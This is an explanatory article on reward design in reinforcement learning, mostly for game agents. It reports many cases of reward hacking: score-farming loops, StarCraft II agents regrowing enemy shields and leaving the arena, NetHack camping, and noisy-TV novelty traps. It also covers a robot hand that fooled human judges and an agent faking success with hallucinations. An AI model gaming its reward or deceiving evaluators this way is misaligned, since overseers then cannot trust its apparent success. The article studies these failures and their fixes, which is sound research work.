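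OpenAI ran into the same problem while building Gym Retro, a platform with more than 1,000 console games for training agents and the predecessor of Stable-Retro. *Gym Retro* (2018) reports numerous games in which agents trained on the change in score farmed points instead of completing the game. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters looped endlessly because looping earned points quickly.

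The Farama Foundation warns that in some games a player can stand in one place and earn unlimited points by attacking the same enemy each time it reappears. It recommends replacing the score in such games with another reward, though the replacement often works only for that game. In a platform game, for example, the designer could reward the furthest position reached, as Nichol and colleagues did in Sonic.

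In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) observed an agent farming points in the Atari game Alien. It picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for destroying each new arrival. It could not tell when the invincibility ran out. The researchers did not clip rewards, and they note that this drew their agents towards high-scoring events, sometimes away from the game's main objective. Clipping would reduce this pull, but the agent could still earn rewards steadily by destroying enemies as they appeared.

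### Staying near the surface in NetHack

A score can also reward cautious play that never leads to victory. To win NetHack, a dungeon game with a text display, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and death is permanent. An agent would almost never win by chance, so researchers usually reward the change in score, which depends on kills, gold, depth and knowledge of objects. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard training software, questioned whether this reward was enough for an agent to solve the game.

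Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters there instead of going deeper. But according to the organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), some teams had deliberately restricted their agents to the top levels, and the three best entries were hand-written programs that did not learn. At least some of the camping was therefore a choice by teams that wanted to score well.

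The ranking rule encouraged that choice. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent came close to ascending, so in practice the median decided the ranking. In a made-up example, a cautious agent always scores 5,000, while a bold one scores 2,000 in six games out of ten and 50,000 in the other four. The bold agent has a mean of 21,200, but the cautious one ranks higher because its median is 5,000 and the bold agent's is 2,000.

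The competition software also rotated the type of character, so teams had to do well with weak characters too. Staying on the top levels protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. But food runs out quickly for a player who does not explore, and Hambro and colleagues think this probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation. Some agents ended their games on purpose once they reached a certain score, to save time. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300 points, which Hambro and colleagues consider only just above a beginner's score.

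The score still gives some information about progress. In a sample of 20,000 winning NetHack games by human players, the average score was 6.98 million. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the change in score, but it also reports a separate measure of progress because the score does not always track progress towards winning. The separate measure makes the evaluation more informative, but agents still have an incentive to camp during training.

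### Letting enemies recover in StarCraft II

Hand-written rewards can create loops that the game's score does not have. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damage and for each enemy killed. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) lists the bonuses before scaling as 10 points per kill and 200 for killing every enemy.

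Some enemy units have shields that agents must deplete before they can damage the unit's health. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the shields regenerate once a unit has been out of combat for a certain time. The reward counted damage to shields as well as health. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of killing the unit when they could.

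For example, suppose the last enemy has 50 shield points and 100 health points. Killing it at once earns 150 points for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory, or 360. Agents that first strip the shield ten extra times, letting it recharge each time, earn 500 more points and can still win. If their own units are safe, only discounting and the time limit give them a reason to finish.

The designers later patched the exploit. One standard fix for a loop like this is to subtract a point of reward for every shield point an enemy regains, so that a full cycle earns nothing, as with potential-based shaping. The other is to reward damage only when it brings the enemy's combined shield and health below its previous minimum. Both fixes keep the reward for the first 150 points of damage.

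The benchmark also offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Agents cannot earn this reward by farming shields, but they get no feedback until the battle ends.

### Bugs in the game and the training software

Even a reward for winning can fail if the software has a gap. In early StarCraft II experiments without reward shaping, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues saw rewards rise and thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over the units and was good enough to win, so the agents received the reward without fighting. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over. According to Dharna and colleagues, the equivalent fix to the reward would have been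 a penalty for leaving the area.

In the Atari game Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found two exploits in the game, one within the rules and one that relied on a bug. They trained their agents with an evolution strategy. In each round, the program makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, runs each one through a single game, and combines the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. The method uses only each game's total score, so neither discounting nor clipping affects the result.

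In one solution, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points to regain the lost life and repeat the process. This loop works only if the episode continues after a lost life, as it did in this experiment.

In the other solution, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million within the 25,000-step time limit. The skilled human in Mnih and colleagues' 2013 comparison scored 18,900. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this jump in the agent's score happened.

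The same network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games, which had slightly different starting conditions. The other 22 games ended with low scores, so the network's average of 263,242 points isn't typical of either kind of game. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. A designer who wants the agent to play normally could fix the bug in the game's code or, without knowing its cause, end the episode when the score rises faster than ordinary play allows.

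Agents can also exploit errors in a learned simulation of a game. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's simulation of the shooting game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made their fireballs disappear as they formed. The real game does not work this way. The agent had found situations that were rare in the network's training data, where the network predicted wrongly. Any agent that learns from imagined play, as DreamerV3 does, runs this risk, so the designer should evaluate it in the real game.

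### The noisy-TV problem

Agents can also exploit novelty bonuses, because randomness can look like novelty. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for their prediction errors. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers soon found that such agents were drawn to unpredictable events that they could learn nothing from.

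The problem follows from the formula for the bonus. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

bonus = −log p

where p is the probability the agent's model gave to what happened next. In a familiar corridor, a good model predicts the next view with near certainty, so p is close to 1 and the bonus is close to 0. Now imagine a television that switches to one of 30 channels at random. Even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/30, so the bonus is log 30, or about 3.4, every time. More training cannot reduce it.

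Burda and colleagues had not noticed this effect in their experiments on ordinary games, so they built a test for it in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. PPO never found the goal without a bonus, but agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

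They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. This happened whether agents predicted features from an inverse model or random features. An inverse model filters out changes that the agent does not cause, but here the agent changed the channel itself.

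RND is less vulnerable to a television with a limited set of channels, because its predictor does not have to predict which screen comes next. Once the predictor has trained on all 30 channels often enough, the agent no longer earns a large bonus for watching. If the television shows endless new pictures, the prediction error may stay high, and so may the bonus.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time. Watching television gave the largest bonuses. Of the bonus methods compared, only an extension of RND with a memory did better than PPO without a bonus, by 0.9 to 0.85. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents with RND spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as agents trained to reach a given goal. But the television lowered the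 success rates of the two groups by similar amounts, about 11 and 8 percent respectively, so an agent can evidently waste a lot of time on noise and still learn the task.

### Watching water and flowers in Pokémon Red

The noisy-television problem can also occur in ordinary games. In Pokémon Red, the player travels between towns, catches and trains creatures, and battles other trainers. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward such as a badge, so Peter Whidden gave his agent a novelty bonus. At each step, the program compared a shrunken copy of the screen with stored copies of earlier screens. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new copy.

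The bonus quickly led the agent out of its starting room, but the agent then stayed in one part of the first town. The water, flowers and people there all moved independently, so they kept producing new combinations on the screen. To use made-up numbers, if the water and flowers each had four images and two people could each stand in 50 places, there would be 4 × 4 × 50 × 50 = 40,000 different screens. The agent could collect rewards there much more easily than by travelling to the next town.

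Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new. The animations changed too little of the picture to pass it, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. But too high a threshold would also exclude small changes that matter, such as an opened door.

Dharna and colleagues note that the problem would not have arisen if the agent had received a description of the scene, such as a list of visible objects, instead of pixels. They warn that the problem might then recur at a higher level, with the agent finding ways to produce unfamiliar descriptions.

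### Paying for learning progress

Another remedy, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for prediction errors. A television showing random images causes large errors, but they do not shrink with training, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. The agent is still rewarded for exploring an unfamiliar room until its predictions there stop improving.

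Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version of this idea called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks:

- A dynamics model predicts the next screen from the current screen and the action.
- An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update.

The program updates both at regular intervals. At each step, it computes

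bonus = expected log error before the update − actual log error now

If the expected error in a corridor was 0.08 and the new error is 0.04, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. If the error for a television showing random pictures stays around 0.25, the bonus is slightly positive for some pictures and slightly negative for others, and averages about zero.

Hou and colleagues show that a single direct comparison of the previous and current dynamics models' errors can be negative even when the model has learned something. The error model avoids this by estimating the average error for similar situations. They also prove that under certain assumptions the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. The proof assumes normally distributed noise that is independent from step to step. Random photographs on a television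 do not meet these assumptions, so the case for LPM in such settings depends on experiments.

One experiment compared the bonuses for an unchanging image and a sequence of random handwritten digits. LPM's bonus fell to about zero for both after about 150 training steps. An earlier method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the random digits a larger bonus until then.

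In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents explored using only the bonus. LPM agents visited the most places when one wall showed random static (1,434) and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). In Hou and colleagues' figures for the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from places already seen in the episode did slightly better than LPM. It reached 1,276 places, while LPM's overall average implies about 1,269. Hou and colleagues nevertheless say LPM did best in all three versions.

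LPM's disadvantage without noise was clearer in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agents visited. In the noisy version, an extra action replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
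| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added. But its lead over the disagreement bonus was only six points, each method had just five runs, and LPM's results varied widely between runs. Without noise, four of the six other methods did better than LPM. A designer whose game has little randomness may therefore lose more than they gain by choosing LPM.

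Hou and colleagues also tested LPM on the Atari games Space Invaders, Up and Down and Ms. Pac-Man, each with and without idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best results in four of the six comparisons. In Space Invaders, the photographs lowered LPM's score by 3.9 percent, while the method that had done best without them lost its entire score. An agent could avoid the photographs by never choosing an idle action, which may be easier than ignoring water that moves in the background of every screen.

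In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM earned some game reward within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. Hou and colleagues' reimplementation of Never Give Up earned none in 50 million steps, but this is a weak test because the method's published results came after 35 billion frames. These runs also don't show whether LPM would keep its lead in longer training.

Rewarding learning progress also has a drawback. If the dynamics model makes no progress for a while on something difficult but learnable, the bonus disappears there just as it does for noise, and the agent then has no incentive to collect the data the model needs.

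### Why a score loop lasts longer than a novelty trap

A score loop gives the agent the same reward every time. In the made-up race above, a circle of the lagoon earns 300 points on the first lap and on the ten-thousandth. Longer training makes the agent better at circling. The loop ends only if the points stop reappearing, the episode ends, or the agent finds something that earns more points.

A novelty bonus normally fades with repeated visits. With the count-based bonus, the ten-thousandth visit earns a hundredth as much as the first. The agent stays in one place only if something there keeps producing changes that count as new, such as random channels or combinations of moving water and flowers. An episodic bonus renews at the start of each game but still fades during the game.

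Adding a fading novelty bonus to the score may help an agent discover the rest of the course, but once the bonus has faded, the agent will still return to the lagoon if circling there earns the most points. A designer can protect the final policy from a noisy television by training it on the game reward alone, as Never Give Up does with its zero-weight policy. This would not stop the circling in CoastRunners, because the game reward itself encourages it.

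## Testing, revising and replacing a hand-written reward

Designers learned of many of the exploits described so far only when an agent used them. A designer can find some exploits before an agent does by working out on paper the reward for a few imagined games, and by playing the game while watching the reward. If a good reward is too hard to write by hand, a language model can write it or the agent can learn it from people's judgements, though both methods have also produced faulty rewards.

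### Before training

The designer starts by listing five or six plausible runs, which should include a good win, a slow win, a real attempt that fails, a character that never moves, a quick death, and a run that repeats whatever earns the most reward until time runs out. The designer ranks these runs from best to worst without looking at the reward, then computes each run's return with the discount factor the agent will use. If the two orders differ, the reward is faulty, and more training will only reinforce the wrong behavior.

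This check needs no agent and no computing time, but it covers only the runs on the list. It would have caught the circling in CoastRunners only if someone had thought of a boat that stays in the lagoon. The designer can find more runs like this to add to the list by going through the game for anything that comes back, such as enemies that reappear, shields that recharge or rooms the player can re-enter.

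The equivalent test for a novelty bonus is to leave the character standing still. If the agent keeps receiving the bonus, as it would have beside the water and flowers in Pokémon Red, changes on the screen are triggering it without any exploration.

Then the designer plays the game with the reward displayed, once to win and once to collect as much reward as possible without winning. If a reward appears when it shouldn't, or doesn't appear when it should, the cause is often a misread variable or a wrong sign.

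### A ranking check with numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a grid and water in another, with walls in between. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only while it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

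A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. That led to these values:

- hungry and thirsty: −1
- hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- thirsty but not hungry: −0.35
- neither: 1

Each number looks sensible by itself, but the numbers also need to be checked together. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the 4 × 4 version of the grid, and three agents each have 29 steps. The first has just drunk. It walks to the food, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, walks back and drinks. The second has also just drunk, but it stays at the water and keeps drinking. The third is already thirsty and does nothing.

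| Run | Steps without hunger | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, eat, walk back, drink | 10 | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 + 0.3 = 4.0 |
| Keep drinking | 0 | 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 29 × (−1) = −29 |

The reward ranks drinking above eating, and discounting at γ = 0.99 does not change the order. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely.

Changing the 0.3 to 0 puts the eating run ahead, 1 to 0, but that run was lucky because the agent went 19 steps before becoming thirsty, compared with ten on average. If the agent eats for only five steps, the trip totals −4 and staying at the water scores higher again. A reward that simply encodes the goal, 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, ranks the eating run first in both cases.

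Whether a reward works also depends on the level's layout. Another participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. Yet the reward this participant submitted gives 0.5 for that state, −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, and 1 for being neither. With food three steps from the water, a trip with ten steps of eating earns 11.85, while drinking for the same 17 steps earns 8.5. At nine steps, the totals are almost equal, 14.55 for the trip and 14.5 for drinking, so with average luck drinking earns more. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that the reward was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. The designer should therefore repeat the ranking on the hardest level as well as the first.

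### Eight checks written for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, developed eight simple checks of this kind and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all of them and suspect that the same flaws are common elsewhere. They wrote the checks for driving, but a game designer can ask much the same questions:

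- Does the reward rank runs in the same order as people do?
- Does it include shaping that could change the best policy? (Potential-based shaping is the safe form.)
- How much risk would the agent accept for a given gain?
- Is there a loophole that the agent could learn to use?
- Does the reward leave out something the designer cares about?
- Do two terms reward the same thing twice?
- Did the designer arrive at the reward by trial and error?
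- Does the description of the task leave out something that affects the result, such as the discount factor or the rule for ending an episode?

A designer can check how much risk a reward encourages with one line of arithmetic. Suppose a platform game gives 100 for reaching the exit, −10 for dying and 0 for staying put, and one jump separates the player from the exit. If the jump succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 100p − 10(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/11, so the agent would take a jump that kills it nearly ten times out of eleven. A designer who wants it to jump only at better than even odds has to raise the penalty for dying to 100.

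### During training

The designer should record each term of the reward separately as well as the total. In a made-up platform game, the agent earns reward for coins, distance and finishing the level:

| | Coins | Distance | Finishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 5 | 60 | 10 | 75 |
| Later in training | 95 | 20 | 0 | 115 |

The total has gone up by half, but the agent has stopped finishing levels.

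In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a program that warns of this pattern when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes its task in fewer than 20 percent of episodes. In one case, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the reward included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward but succeeding in only about 5 percent of episodes.

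Recordings of play show problems that don't appear in any log, such as the StarCraft II agents leaving the fighting to the game's built-in player. It helps to watch typical episodes as well as the best ones, and to start early, before the agent's whole policy depends on a loophole.

### After training

The designer should judge the finished agent by something that was not part of its reward, such as the share of races it finishes or the opinion of a person who has watched it play. An electronics example in Dharna and colleagues' collection shows why. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They scored each circuit on a two-millisecond sample of its output, and one scored almost perfectly. When they viewed its output on an oscilloscope, they saw that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio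 receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

An independent measure becomes less independent once the designer uses it to choose between rewards. After ten revisions, the chosen reward may be the one that happened to do well on the levels used for testing. A designer who expects to revise often should set aside a few levels and use them only once, at the end.

### What trial and error does to a reward

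Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way usually keep the learning algorithm fixed, or nearly so, and change the reward until the agent succeeds. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether the resulting reward also works with other algorithms.

They first ran an experiment without human participants. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty with Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Under one of the rewards, agents spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training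 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

Some of this is unsurprising, because changing γ can change which policy is best and many of the 5,196 rewards probably described the task badly. A comparison between algorithms is more informative, because it used 107 human-written rewards that described the task correctly, at least in the easy layouts. The correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, so how well a reward worked with one algorithm was a poor predictor of how well it would work with another.

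The 30 participants, more than half of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain reward for not being hungry, yet 97 percent of participants added something to it. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout.

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and whose final choice was valid in the easy layouts. They used three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent), a discarded reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger with Double DQN and submitted one that gave 1,031. The criterion is easy to meet, since someone who tried four rewards had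 three discarded ones that could each win with any of the three algorithms, but even a much lower rate would be a problem for anyone who reuses a published reward.

The participants' explanations suggest a cause. Most (83 percent) set the numbers by asking how good each situation was, as the designer of the drinking agent did. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, which a designer has to consider when doing the ranking check.

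A designer who has tuned a reward until one agent succeeds knows only that the reward works for that agent. It makes sense to train a second algorithm on the reward and try another discount factor before relying on it. Comparisons between algorithms need more care, because a reward tuned with one algorithm gives it an advantage. If an agent's score drops when researchers remove a component, the component may have been useful, or the reward may have been tuned to an agent that had it.

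### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, outraced top human players with a reward that machine-learning experts and game designers had refined over time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to get the same result from a one-sentence instruction to win races, obey the rules of motorsport and be a good sport. Their system goes through four rounds of the following steps:

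1. A language model writes ten rewards as program code.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements of driving.
3. The system trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A model that can process video compares every pair of agents and picks the best one.
5. A person describes in words how the best agent drives, and the language model uses the description in the next round.

The filter automates the ranking check. A reward that ranks P of n pairs of runs the same way as the earlier judgements scores (2P − n)/n, so matching 8 of 10 pairs gives 0.6 and ranking at random gives about 0. When Ma and colleagues tested the filter, it predicted the judge's later choices reliably only with about 100 judgements. Their runs collected at most 40, so it probably contributed little. The manual check is also limited by small samples. Five ranked runs make only ten pairs, so a reward that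 ranks all ten correctly may still be bad, although one that gets a clear case wrong needs fixing.

To evaluate the agents, Ma and colleagues started them in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent that spent too long in collisions or off the track counted as last, with limits set by the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole process ten times in each of three versions:

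| Version | Runs whose agent stayed within the limits | Runs whose agent finished ahead of GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round instead of ten | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Three wins in ten is a strong result for a one-sentence instruction, although the test used only one car on one track. The human feedback mattered most for conduct, since most runs without it produced agents that broke the limits. The video model agreed with human judges on 74 percent of pairs, almost as often as the judges agreed with each other (79 percent). With video but no data on speed and position, it agreed on only 63 percent, so a designer who uses a model to evaluate recordings should also give it the game's data.

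*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system tested on simulated robots rather than video games. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks, writes one reward term for each, and has a model score recordings of the trained robot on each subtask. In one task, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso instead. The package reached its destination, so a success rate would not have revealed the problem. The model detected the weak hand contact in the recording and rewrote the reward so that moving the package earned nothing unless both hands touched it.

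The comparison system, Eureka, also has a language model write and revise rewards, but it uses only reward statistics. On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions and Eureka scored 0.47, but Eureka succeeded slightly more often. One of Eureka's robots delivered the package by throwing it. A language model gave the scores for following instructions, and it may have missed the same errors as the model that guided RDA. RDA also struggled when an early subtask conflicted with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

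### Why these rewards fail, and what repairs them

Wang and colleagues studied how reward functions fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for nine small grid worlds, then trained PPO agents on them. Two faults recurred. Some reward functions gave so much for routine steps that the reward for finishing hardly counted, as with the agent that walked in circles. In others, Claude had misread the game's interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

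In a second version, the program trained an agent briefly on each reward, checked for warning signs such as high reward with low success, and sent the findings back to the model for up to three revisions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed the task at the end of training:

| Task | Game reward only | Model's first reward | After revision | Hand-written reward |
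|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal on an 8 × 8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

Revising the reward recovered most of the lost performance in the two key tasks. In the lava task, agents still did worse with the revised reward than with no added reward.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from general advice, not from diagnosing a particular agent. When the model received only the success rate and the average reward, revision brought success on the corridor task to 11.5 percent. With a fixed list of common mistakes but no diagnosis, it reached 70.7 percent. Wang and colleagues then gave the model the same list and a complete description of the interface before it wrote its first reward. Across three models and the two key tasks, none of the six differences between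 first and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the corridor, Claude Opus 5 went from 84.2 to 99.9 percent, while Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5. A designer who uses a language model should therefore start with a thorough prompt and expect less improvement from revisions.

An unsuitable warning can also lead to a good reward being made worse. In simulated running tasks, the program had no definition of success, so it recorded a success rate of zero. The rule that flags high reward with low success therefore raised an alarm in every round, which led the model to remove useful parts of the reward. On one task, agents trained on the default reward scored 882, while agents trained on the revised reward for the same total number of episodes scored 525.

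A language model can also supply the reward by judging play directly. *Motif* (2023), by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, had a language model compare pairs of messages from NetHack, fitted a reward to its choices and added this to the game's own reward. One task was to find a character called the Oracle. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success. A hallucinating player sees creatures in the shape of other creatures, so something nearby eventually looks like the Oracle. The loophole was in the task's hand-written test, which counted this as finding the Oracle, and the language model's reward did not close it.

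### Learning the reward from human comparisons

People can also judge the play themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained Atari agents that never received the score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to give every moment of play a reward that would explain these choices. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the network's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

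e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for one clip and 1 for the other, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 73 percent. Training raises the probability of the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the predicted reward, and the next clips come from its new behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues used about 5,500 human comparisons in each of seven games and blacked out the score. The agents improved substantially in most games but usually did not match agents trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it can learn little from the score. People preferred clips in which the agent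 came closer to overtaking, which in effect rewarded progress without anyone having to write a formula for it.

People have to keep comparing clips while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The early clips had not shown such play, so nobody could have rejected it.

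This method can also reward the wrong behavior when human judges can't see clearly what happened. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges approved. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. In a video game, the designer can reduce this risk by showing judges several camera angles or the game's internal data, and by confirming success separately.

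### Should reward design be a field of its own?

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers give far too little attention to designing reward functions. The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but it largely determines what the agent does. A program that learns the board game Othello by self-play would become superhuman at losing if it received +1 for losing and −1 for winning. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from pleasure and pain but seldom study what triggers them.

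His main concern is future agents with general intelligence, which he expects to rely on reinforcement learning more than language models do. He believes the wrong reward would make such an agent indifferent to whether people live or die, and says nobody knows the right one. His example is a penalty for lying, which in practice punishes getting caught, because the program can penalize only the lies it detects. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a small example of the same problem.

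Several readers objected to Byrnes's reasons for expecting such agents. He points out that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, whereas self-driving cars have taken experts 15 years and billions of dollars. One reader replied that people have spent more than a century adapting roads, signs and vehicles to human drivers, and that a learner has watched others drive since childhood. Another agreed and added that rewards affect how fast a learner improves but probably explain little of this gap. These objections weaken the comparison with human learning but don't address the claim that rewards get too little study.

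A third reader asked why anyone should think the brain works by reinforcement learning. Byrnes conceded that the claim is controversial and said much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term. Another reader thought Byrnes had defined the field too narrowly, since companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models. This reader said researchers in that area mostly examine the few rewards already in use instead of trying different ones.
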